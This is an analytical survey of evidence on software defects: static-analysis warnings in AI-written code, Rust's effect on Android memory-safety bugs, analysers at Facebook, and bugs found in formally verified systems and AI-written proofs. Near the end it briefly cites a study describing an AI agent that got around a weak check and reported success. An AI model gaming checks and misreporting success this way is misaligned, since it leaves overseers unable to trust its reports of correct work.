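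The AI commits removed slightly more maintainability warnings than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but added about one and a half times as many security warnings as they removed. Of the warnings that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for warnings less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, which suggests that warnings mostly disappear early or not at all. Some warnings may never have reached the main version, because the collection included commits from every branch.

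Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones, because they could not be sure that any recent code was written without AI. Their figures therefore show what kinds of warnings AI commits introduce, but not whether people would have introduced fewer.

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, avoided having to identify AI-generated code by using code known to come from AI. They started from an existing dataset that paired human-written functions from GitHub with versions that ChatGPT had written from the functions' descriptions. They kept 507,044 pairs and had two other models write each function too. All three models are now old. The table shows the share of functions with at least one analyser warning.

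| Written by | Python: defect warning | Python: security warning | Java: defect warning | Java: security warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.5% | 5.6% | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 38.7% | 8.0% | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 8.0% | 69.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-Coder | 62.5% | 5.7% | 27.2% | 6.1% |

Qwen-Coder had the most functions with defect warnings in Python and the fewest in Java, so these warnings don't support any general ranking of people and AI. In human Python code, 47% of the warnings came from a single rule against using parts of an object that are private by convention, which programmers often do on purpose. The security results are more consistent, since every model did worse than people in both languages, though Qwen-Coder was only slightly worse in Python.

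The comparison was also unequal because the human functions came from published projects, where others may have reviewed and corrected them, while the AI functions were first drafts by models without access to the rest of the project. Cotroneo and colleagues also did not test whether the functions worked as described, so a tidy function that returned the wrong answer would have counted as free of defects.

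### Projects before and after they adopted AI

The Cursor study, which found that warnings rose by 30%, has a stronger design. He and colleagues looked for projects with Cursor configuration files and took the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. They matched the 806 adopters with 1,380 projects that had been similarly active over the previous months, and compared how the two groups changed. This design is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that warnings rose from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 115 in the others. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated effect is

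$$(\ln 150 - \ln 100) - (\ln 115 - \ln 100) = 0.266,$$

or an increase of about 30%. (The numbers are invented to match the study's result.)

This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as one team being more careful than another, but not the effect of anything else that changed when the project adopted Cursor. If a team adopted Cursor to begin a large rewrite, the estimated effect of Cursor would include warnings that the rewrite would have caused anyway.

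He et al. also found that code complexity rose by about 42%. They then fitted a second model that accounted for the previous month's figures as well as the amount of code. In this model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. They concluded that much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. But the first model also adjusted for the amount of code, so it is unclear whether the code written with Cursor had more warnings per line.

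The effects were larger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files also wrote at least 80% of the commits, as you would expect if Cursor caused them. But half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so the results may not apply to a company where several people check each change. The projects adopted Cursor in 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much better.

Agarwal and colleagues' study of coding agents did not separate projects by how their teams had set up the agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* did, and linked storing written instructions for the agent with the code to a smaller loss of quality. The instructions may help, but teams that write them are probably also more careful in other ways.

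Khosravani and Mockus came closest to counting bugs. For each bug fix that a person made, they checked whether AI had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. That ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. Khosravani and Mockus took these results as evidence against the idea that AI commits introduce more defects than human ones.

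The ratio can be low even if AI code is no better than human code. Suppose a project has 90 human commits, then adopts an agent, and then has 5 more human commits and 5 equally good ones by the agent. The agent made 5% of all commits. If bug fixes are spread evenly over the human commits, only 5 in 95 come after the adoption, and AI made the previous change in about half of those, or 2.6% of all bug fixes. The ratio of 2.6% to 5% is about 0.53. The study probably includes many bug fixes from before the projects adopted AI, since it counts more than 60 million.

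The count also leaves out bugs that people fixed with an agent's help and committed under the agent's name. This could matter a great deal, because 55% of Claude Code's commit messages mentioned fixing bugs, compared with 42% of human commit messages in the same projects.

Khosravani and Mockus also measured how often developers completely undid a commit. Developers undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human ones, and 1.4% of OpenHands's commits, compared with 1.0% of human ones. Developers usually fix a bug without undoing the whole commit, so these rates cover only a small part of the defects.

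## Company records of defects after new tools were adopted

A company that adopts a tool can compare its own defects before and after. The product and most of the staff stay the same, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between unrelated projects. The company also has records that outsiders rarely see, such as crash reports from users' phones, the changes it had to withdraw and the hours each task took. It can have millions of lines of code, enough to study vulnerabilities that are too rare for an experiment.

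The main weakness of these records is that they usually have no control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Companies also choose what to publish. Suppose 20 companies adopt a useless tool, and by chance defects fall at ten of them and rise at the other ten. If only the first ten write about it, readers see ten successes and no failures. The people who write these reports have often also built the tool.

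### How Rust prevents a use-after-free

The most striking company figures come from Android, Google's operating system for phones, where programmers now write much of the new low-level code in Rust instead of C or C++. C and C++ largely leave it to the programmer to decide when to release memory. A use-after-free occurs when a program releases a block of memory and then uses it anyway, as in this C code:

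```c
int *scores = malloc(3 * sizeof(int));
scores[0] = 4;
int *first = &scores[0];
free(scores);
printf("%d\n", *first);
```

The fourth line releases the list and the fifth reads from it. Some compilers warn about a case this obvious, but the language doesn't require them to reject it, and the program may print the right number during testing. In a large program, the same memory may hold something else by the time it is read. An attacker who controls the new contents can sometimes take over the program.

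The equivalent Rust program doesn't compile:

```rust
let scores = vec![4, 8, 6];
let first = &scores[0];
drop(scores);
println!("{}", first);
```

In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Here the variable `scores` owns the list. The second line borrows part of the list, so `first` can refer to it without owning it. The third line passes the list to `drop`, which releases it. The compiler rejects the program because the last line still uses `first`. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the program compiles. A related rule prevents one part of a program from changing a value while another part holds an ordinary reference to it, which also prevents data races.

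Some code can't follow these rules, such as code that controls hardware or calls a C library. Programmers can put it in a block marked `unsafe`, where they may follow pointers and call functions that the compiler can't check. Rust's other checks still apply inside the block. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks.

One unsafe block caused a flaw in the Rust version of Binder, the driver through which Android's programs communicate. Binder keeps some items in linked lists, where each item has pointers to its neighbours. The block removed an item from its list, and the developers had written in a comment that this was safe because the item could only be in that list or in none. The compiler could not check this claim. Another function moved all the items to a temporary list and then released the lock that kept other threads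 away. Two threads could then change the same pointers at once, which corrupted memory and crashed the system. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw in Linux 6.18 and the fix in 6.18.1.

### One vulnerability in five million lines

By November 2025, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical rate for its C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million lines, so Vander Stoep describes the reduction as more than a thousandfold.

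The one vulnerability was in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. The code could write past the end of a block of memory, which could have let an attacker run code on the phone remotely (The Hacker News, 2025). Google fixed the vulnerability before any public release, and Android's memory allocator, Scudo, had already made it impossible to exploit. Scudo surrounds large blocks with guard pages, areas of memory that no program may access, so the faulty write caused a crash instead of silently corrupting memory. The crash helped Google find the bug, but the cause was unclear from the crash reports, which delayed the response.

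Chance alone can't account for much of the gap, even though the rate is based on only one event. If such discoveries occur at random, a count of one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of up to about 5.6. That would be 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

The difference in age is a more serious problem. The C and C++ figure is historical, so it includes vulnerabilities that people took years to find. Android's programmers wrote very little Rust before 2023, so some vulnerabilities in the newer code are probably still undiscovered. If people had found only one in ten of the Rust vulnerabilities so far, the true ratio would be 500 rather than 5,000. The two bodies of code also do different jobs. Code that decodes files from strangers gives attackers more opportunities than code that handles only the phone's own data, and Google's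 comparison doesn't adjust for this.

Google uses the same density to argue that even unsafe Rust is safer than C. About 200,000 of its 5 million lines of Rust, or 4 percent, are unsafe. At the C and C++ rate, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks have so few vulnerabilities because most checks still apply, programmers keep the blocks small and self-contained, and reviewers read them more carefully. If careful review is an important reason, a team that used unsafe blocks more casually would have more vulnerabilities.

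### What people found in Rust code later

The Binder flaw became public a month after Google's figures. The kernel's developers announced it alongside more than 150 vulnerabilities in C code, according to It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash*. That comparison means little, because the kernel is overwhelmingly written in C. OSV's entry rates the flaw's severity as high, with a possible loss of confidentiality as well as crashes, which casts doubt on the article's claim that it only causes crashes.

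More Binder flaws followed in 2026. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434*, one could let a local attacker write to memory that should be read-only, which might help them gain extra privileges if combined with another vulnerability. Google's post doesn't make clear whether its 5 million lines include this driver. If they do, these two memory flaws raise the count from one to three, or 0.6 per million lines, still about 1,700 times lower than the C and C++ figure. The count would have to reach 50 to reduce the advantage to a hundredfold.

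The other Rust flaws in Binder help show where the language helps. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23194*, an empty list made the driver try to write eight bytes past the end of a buffer. A check caught the attempt, and the calling program received an error message. The mistake came from a convention in the C version that gave 0 a special meaning even though it was also a valid length. The programmers replaced it with a Rust type that keeps the two meanings separate. In OSV's *CVE-2026-64466* (2026), the driver left an entry in two lists when it should have removed it. Rust's ownership rules don't prevent that, because leftover entries don't break any rule about memory.

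In the same month, developers recorded a use-after-free in the C version of Binder. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64468 kernel* (2026), the code looked up the process that should receive a message and then released a lock, so the process could end before the code used it again. Safe Rust would have rejected this pattern. These flaws are too few to establish a defect rate for either version, but they fit the expectation that Rust programmers still make logical mistakes, fewer of which corrupt memory.

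### The effect on all vulnerabilities

The thousandfold figure covers only memory safety. Vander Stoep reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, down from more than 70% in 2019. More than 80% of the vulnerabilities now found are of other kinds, such as missing permission checks, which Rust's memory rules don't address.

The memory-safety share of vulnerabilities can also fall while the total rises. Suppose Android once had 70 memory-safety vulnerabilities a year and 30 others, and the memory-safety share then fell to 20%. If the others stayed at 30, there would be 7.5 memory-safety vulnerabilities a year, and the total would have fallen by about 62%. If the others rose to 120, there would be 30 memory-safety vulnerabilities a year, and the total would have risen by half.

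Monthly totals from 2026 don't settle which is closer to the truth. Google fixed 25 Android vulnerabilities in October (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and 216 in November (The Hacker News, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*, 2026). These totals combine every kind of flaw and vary too much from month to month to show a trend.

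Even so, there is strong evidence that Rust prevents most memory-safety vulnerabilities in new code, because the size of the gap is consistent with the compiler rejecting the mistakes that became rarer. The exact factor by which Rust reduces these vulnerabilities is much less certain, but it hardly matters to a company deciding whether to switch. Preventing only 90% of them would still remove 63 of the 70 in the example.

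### Rollbacks and review time

Google's other figures cover defects more broadly. Android's developers rolled back (withdrew after merging) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review.

Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, and only those by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. This makes it less likely that the results are due to better programmers choosing Rust. But programmers may use Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to old ones that many other parts depend on. Changes to those old components can break more code in either language. Google could test this by comparing changes to components of the same age.

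The size of the benefit is also hard to judge because the post gives the ratio but not the rates. A drop from 8% to 2% would save far more work than a drop from 0.4% to 0.1%. A rollback happens only if somebody notices a problem serious enough to withdraw the whole change, so silent errors like the wrong mean in `late_mean` would rarely appear in these figures.

Shorter reviews are even harder to interpret. Reviewers may finish sooner because the compiler has already ruled out whole kinds of mistake, or because they trust the compiler and read less carefully. The low rollback rate supports the first explanation. Google's engineers also said in a 2022 survey that Rust code was easier to review and more likely to be correct.

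### Infer at Facebook

Rust's compiler rejects programs that break its rules, but an analyser only prints warnings, so its effect depends on whether developers act on them. Facebook's developers fixed almost none of the Infer issues they received as a list, but over 70% of those they saw during code review. The analysis and its share of false warnings, which the Infer team had put at under 20%, were the same in both cases. Infer misses most known bugs, but finding more would have achieved almost nothing while developers ignored the list.

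*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports two problems that the company's developers described with warnings about old code. The first is that a developer has to stop other work and remember how the old code works, whereas a warning during review concerns code the developer is already thinking about. The second is that it is often hard to tell who should fix an old issue, and the person who caused it may have left the company. A warning about a new change goes to the person who just wrote it.

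Speed matters because engineers have to weigh warnings that arrive after a merge against their other work. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes how an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting. Infer took more than an hour to analyse a whole app, so for code review Facebook's engineers had it examine only the changed code and whatever that code affected, which took about 15 minutes on average. They also had it hide issues that existed before the change.

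The comparison was not an experiment. The list contained issues in code already in use, so developers may have reasonably assumed that anything serious would have caused trouble by then, which they could not assume about new code. This probably explains part of the difference, but is unlikely to explain a change from almost nothing to 70%.

By 2019, Facebook's developers had resolved more than 100,000 issues reported by Infer. Some of those issues would never have caused a failure, and the company didn't publish crash rates with and without Infer, so the count doesn't show how many failures the tool prevented. A high fix rate doesn't show that warnings are valuable either, since developers may fix trivial ones because it takes a few seconds. Developers fixed only about half of Infer's warnings about data races, yet told the Infer team that they appreciated these warnings because such bugs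 are very hard to track down.

Facebook's other analyser, Zoncolan, is closer to a dedicated check. Its developers started from a list of the company's worst past security bugs and asked how an analyser could have caught each one. Most of these bugs no longer needed a rule, because a newer language or framework had made them impossible, much as Rust does for use-after-free. The rest mainly involved untrusted data travelling through several functions to a sensitive operation. In one example, an attacker could replace a member's number with a specially written address, causing a form for adding someone to a group to delete the user's account instead.

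Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook found by any method, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. The total excludes bugs that nobody found, as with Wagner and colleagues' shares. The timing of warnings mattered here as well. Facebook had enabled only about a third of Zoncolan's categories for code review, but over six months these caught 211 severe issues before the code was merged, compared with 122 that the full set found in existing code. Facebook sent less certain warnings to a security engineer first, so developers mostly saw reliable ones.

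### AI generation and review for 300 engineers

At Tata 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy, 300 engineers used an in-house AI system called DeputyDev for a year. *Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average time from opening a proposed change to closing it fell from 150.5 hours in the first six months to 99.6 in the next six. The company also shipped about 28% more code.

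Reducing bugs was one of the tool's goals, but the study reports no defect rate. Engineers most often named the tool's ability to identify bugs as its best feature, and 71% found its reviews helpful, but these opinions don't establish how many bugs reached users. With 28% more code, defects per line would have to fall by 22% to keep the total number of defects constant. A feature for accepting AI suggestions automatically led to quality problems, and the company soon disabled it.

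The faster reviews also cannot be credited to AI review, because it was already in use during the six "baseline" months. The changes in March 2025 were the introduction of AI code generation and unspecified improvements to the process.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the 30 heaviest users with the 30 lightest. The heavy users shipped 61% more code than before and the light users 11% less, which they treat as strong evidence that the tool caused the difference. They state that the two groups had similar productivity beforehand, but in their own data the light users had shipped 253,332 lines in the earlier period and the heavy users 168,676. Groups that start this far apart often move closer together by chance, or because people finish one project and start another.

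### Defects per task before and after AI feedback

Goruslu (2026), in *Learning from Past Mistakes*, counted defects at a large, unnamed company that builds web systems for government, finance and healthcare. AI models helped sort 374 past defects by the kind of human error behind them, but did not review new code. Each developer then received periodic private messages about their own recurring mistakes. For example, one developer was told that their bugs often came from assuming a database record existed when it didn't.

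Goruslu compared the three months before the messages began with the three months after, for the 19 of 28 developers who were active enough in both periods. The last row of the table is the total minus the targeted mistakes.

| Defects per task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defects | 0.42 | 0.34 | −19% |
| Kinds of mistake named in the messages | 0.22 | 0.14 | −36% |
| All other kinds | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |

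Defects per hour of work fell by a similar amount, from 0.048 to 0.040, so the result doesn't depend on developers splitting their work into smaller tasks. The rate fell for 16 of the 19 developers, but the counts for each developer are small. One typical developer went from 10 defects in 24 tasks to 8 in 26.

The whole decline was in the mistakes that the messages named, but the messages may not have caused it. Easier tasks or less thorough testing alone should have reduced the other kinds too. However, the messages named each developer's most frequent mistakes. A developer who makes two kinds of mistake equally often will, by chance, make more of one kind in any given three months, and that kind will probably be less common in the next three. This effect alone would lower the named kinds and raise the others by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. Combined with a general fall in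 defects for some unrelated reason, it could produce the pattern in the table.

Several changes could explain a general fall in defects. The company had begun to review database designs earlier and to focus code review on the areas where the analysis had found the most errors. The developers were also gaining experience, and the systems were maturing. In interviews, participants credited the more focused reviews as well as the messages. Testers may also have had less time to find faults in code from the later period. Goruslu, who developed the method as a consultant inside the company, describes the result as a tentative association. The company could have isolated the effect of the messages by sending them to a randomly chosen half of the developers for the first three months.

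## Bugs found in formally verified software

Research projects are the main users of formal verification (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*), so few companies have records of defects before and after adopting it. The best evidence comes from researchers who tried hard to find bugs in programs that others had proved correct.

### What a proof of a program covers

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that has unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe how they proved that its 8,700 lines of C match a specification. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each request from a program should do, the detailed design adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. They proved that the C code can do only what the design allows, and that the design can do only what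 the specification allows. If $B$ stands for the set of possible behaviours,

$$B(\text{C code}) \subseteq B(\text{design}) \subseteq B(\text{specification}).$$

Anything true of every behaviour in the specification is therefore true of the C code. In particular, the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

The seL4 proof needs an exact definition of what each line of C does, so the team wrote a mathematical model of how the language behaves on their processor. A proof checker called Isabelle then checked every step. The proof assumes that the model and Isabelle are correct, along with the GCC compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. If GCC mistranslates a correct line, the running kernel is wrong even though the proof is valid. The seL4 project still runs ordinary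 tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

The specification can also be wrong. Klein and colleagues accept this but point out that their specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, which makes mistakes easier to see.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, so its bugs can undermine any program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) fuzzed eleven C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums these printed. If one version's checksum differed from the others, the compiler that produced it was almost certainly at fault.

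The method works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 situations in which a compiler may do anything, such as when a signed integer grows too large for its type. Much of Csmith's code exists to avoid these situations.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that compared 1 with 255, so its result indicated that 1 was larger.

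CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the original program. Csmith exposed six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in its unverified front end, which reads the C text and works out the types. In one case, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the oversized numbers.

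CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to these reports. The researchers tested the new development version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it generated incorrect code.

The raw counts exaggerate the difference between the compilers, because Yang and colleagues put most of their effort into GCC and LLVM, whose developers responded to bug reports, and because CompCert is a much smaller compiler that optimises less. The location of the bugs is better evidence. Csmith found bugs in the middle end, which rewrites programs to make them faster, of all the other compilers, but it found none in CompCert's. Yang and colleagues had designed Csmith to stress the middle end, so they searched hardest where CompCert's proof applied. However, Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion,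 so the result doesn't cover those features.

Fuzzing also greatly improved the unverified compilers. In a test with a million random programs, LLVM 2.7 produced wrong code at a rate of 0.03%, and the next version at 0.0002%. The second rate makes LLVM look more reliable than it was, because its developers had been fixing bugs found by Csmith, which also generated the test programs. Still, the heavily fuzzed compiler was nearly as reliable as a verified one, though only on the kind of program the fuzzer generates.

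### What the proof of CompCert left out

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines each of CompCert's assumptions and the bugs that people had found in the compiler. None of the bugs were in the verified parts. Most were in the last step, which expands and prints the assembly instructions.

This step handles each instruction separately, and the mistakes were ordinary. CompCert printed the inputs of a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. A modified version of the compiler printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite answer for every bit. Another fault, in the code for copying blocks of memory, caused incorrect programs to be generated for four kinds of processor without any warning.

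Some of the bugs in CompCert were in its model of the processor. Some instruction sequences overwrite registers (small stores inside the processor) as scratch space, and the model has to list those registers. For several processors the list was incomplete. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept anything important in the unlisted registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that kept important values there, proved it correct, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

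Coq, the proof checker behind CompCert, has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would trigger such a bug by accident and prove something false about a compiler without noticing. They found no CompCert bugs caused by the tool that translates Coq code into a runnable program, although removing that tool from the trusted computing base gets a lot of attention from academics. Systematically testing every instruction the compiler prints would probably have prevented more of the real bugs than removing the tool.

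Monniaux and Boulmé have worked on a modified CompCert, so they know its faults well but are not neutral. CompCert has far fewer users than GCC, so some bugs in its unverified parts may have gone unnoticed.

Two separate proofs don't automatically combine into one. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, has argued that compiling the kernel with CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof. The two projects use different logics and may make different assumptions about C.

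### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of data on several servers, and their proofs cover the protocols that keep the servers consistent when messages get lost or machines fail. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs by reading the code and fuzzing the network and the file system.

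| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had saved the new one, so a crash at that moment lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

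One of the 11 is a borderline case. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that Verdi's developers had generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed. The logic was correct, but the proof assumed unlimited memory. The function is only a few lines long, and a reader who knew it was verified would have had little reason to suspect a bug.

To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer recognised duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug, since their definition of correctness didn't include that guarantee. A user who accidentally repeated a payment might still consider it a bug. Other teams can test their own specifications the same way, by breaking a program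 on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification.

The most alarming fault was in the build tool, which read the verifier's first message, saying there were no errors, and stopped before the second, saying the prover had crashed. When this happened, the tool would approve any program, even one containing a false assertion. IronFleet's own package could trigger the fault because it included incompatible libraries that crashed the prover.

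Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They also sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems, and 12 were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more features and users. But each of the four had at least one protocol bug that year, which suggests that the proofs prevented real mistakes.

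In the same sample, a perfect proof of the protocol would have prevented only the 12 protocol bugs, about 2% of the 555 reported. Another 70% were in storage on a single machine or in management tools, which the three proofs did not cover. Protocol bugs may be among the most damaging, however, because they can corrupt every copy of the data.

### A program proved correct in Lean

A more recent case involves lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. They used Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of the main theorems is that for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte,

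$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d.$$

In 2026 a programmer had another AI agent attack lean-zip and published the results as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up early after learning that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers then ran for about 19 hours and executed the program more than 105 million times.

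They exposed two bugs. The first was in the part that opens zip archives, which nobody had verified. That code read a size from the file and tried to reserve that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes crashed the program.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap round to zero after $2^{64} - 1$, so for the largest possible $n$ the sum was

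$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read a whole file into them, overwriting the memory that followed. Every version of Lean up to then had the bug, so any Lean program that asked for an array of that size could trigger it, no matter how carefully the program had been proved correct.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is limited evidence for the proofs, because Lean, like Rust, prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. The fuzzers also mainly looked for crashes and memory errors rather than the wrong output that the theorem rules out.

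The theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged. The agents' other proofs, which concern the compression format, make such a failure much less likely, and lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite, according to slides from Lean (2026).

Proof checkers can fail as well. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that the proof checker Lean accepted a tiny bogus proof of that theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the next release candidate included a fix. A team can reduce this risk by also running its proofs through an independently written Lean checker.

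The newsletter Computer Things lists the ways that verified code goes wrong, and includes prover bugs only "for completeness" because they are so much rarer than the rest. But most of the experience with prover bugs comes from people who were trying to write honest proofs. An AI agent that tries thousands of things until the checker accepts one may be more likely to find a loophole by accident. *The Prover Is the Judge*, a 2026 study of security software written by AI agents, describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success.

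### The cost of proof by hand

The proof of seL4 came to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Kleppmann calculates that each line of the kernel took half a person-day to verify. The proof took about 20 person-years in all, 11 for the kernel itself and 9 for reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected to be able to verify a second, similar kernel in 6 person-years.

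CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In a personal account of the field, Donaldson (2026) divides those lines into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for the language definitions and 32,000 for the proof, or about five lines of proof per line of compiler. The ratio is probably lower than seL4's partly because CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, which is easier to reason about than C.

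Later changes can also take a lot of work. The seL4 team added a system call that combined several existing ones, which took a day to write and less than a week to verify. They also added a new kind of temporary permission, which changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof. Verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. Most commercial software changes every week, so this much work would rule out proof for many teams even if they already had a verified first version.

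### Proofs written by AI agents

Older AI tools could do only part of this work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lists a 2020 system that proved 19.4% of 501 theorems from CompCert and a 2024 system that proved 48.3% of a set of 118. These benchmarks left out programs in which several threads share memory, which are among the hardest to verify.

By 2026, agents were verifying whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that agents running Anthropic's Claude completed a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel written for teaching, in 102 days. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also paid for several cloud machines. The agents did the proving, but researchers who knew what they wanted directed them frequently, sending 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day, with a median length of 13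 words.

*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Agents finished it in 29 days. Much of the proof was long but easy, with a separate lemma for each form of instruction, and length matters much less to an agent than to a person. F\*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes another project, in which agents wrote a verified memory manager for the programming language OCaml, with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof.

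The effort saved is hard to calculate exactly because the seL4 figure is in person-years, the newer ones are in calendar days, and the programs and theorems differ. But even if ten people had worked on xv6 every day for all 102 days, the total would be under 3 person-years. The fairest baseline from seL4 is the 6 person-years that its team expected for a second kernel, since newer projects can build on existing tools. The saving is large, though smaller than a comparison with 20 person-years would imply. *The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that the cost for its own security software fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.

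Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* project produced a similar estimate. It translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on program proof into Lean and verified each translation. AI models handled 97% of the statements without help. The developers solved six very hard ones by hand in about two person-days, and the models then completed the rest. The developers estimate that people would have needed about 2.5 person-years for the verification alone. Unlike in most software projects, a program could generate the specification for each translation, because a translation was correct if it was equivalent to the original.

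As proofs take less effort, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the work. The abstract specification of seL4 took about 4 person-months, or 3% of the 11 person-years spent on the kernel's own proof. If that proof took one-thirtieth of the effort, it would need 4.4 person-months, about as much as the specification. A team that wants fewer defects might then gain more from checking the specification than from further reducing the proof effort.

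The defects that survived in the agent-written security software support this. In one case, an encoder for a new type of encryption was correct for only one of its settings. In another, the code derived an encryption key with its parts in the wrong order, and the proof still succeeded. Checks weaker than proof caught such faults. These checks included known test cases, attempts to communicate with other people's software, and human review of the specifications. Donaldson likewise recommends reviewing and fuzzing specifications.

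AI may also reduce the work of changing verified software. Donaldson cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after somebody edits the code. This could matter more than how much work the first proof takes, because it would let teams verify software that they change often.

### How fair is the comparison?

Almost all the evidence above comes from programs that were unusually easy to verify or had unusually good programmers. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, while Cassandra, one of the unverified systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, has 374,000 lines of Java. The seL4 team also simplified the kernel to make the proof possible. The kernel ran on one processor, kept interrupts off most of the time and left device drivers outside the kernel. Some of seL4's reliability may come from this simplicity, which another team could copy without verifying its software.

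The seL4 records help separate the effect of the proof from the skill of the programmers. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had exposed 16 defects. Verification exposed another 144, about 17 per thousand lines, in code that experts had written from a precise design they had already verified. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design. In one place, the code compared a value with zero, but the hardware used 255 to mean that nothing had happened.

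Expertise alone didn't make this code correct. But student projects are not a thorough test, so the 16 defects found in testing and the 144 found in the proof do not show that testing misses 90% of defects. Fuzzing, careful review and a good test suite might have found many of the 144 with much less than 11 person-years of work. They would have been less likely to find the design flaws. The earlier stage of the proof led to about 500 changes in the specification and the detailed design, about half of them related to bugs.

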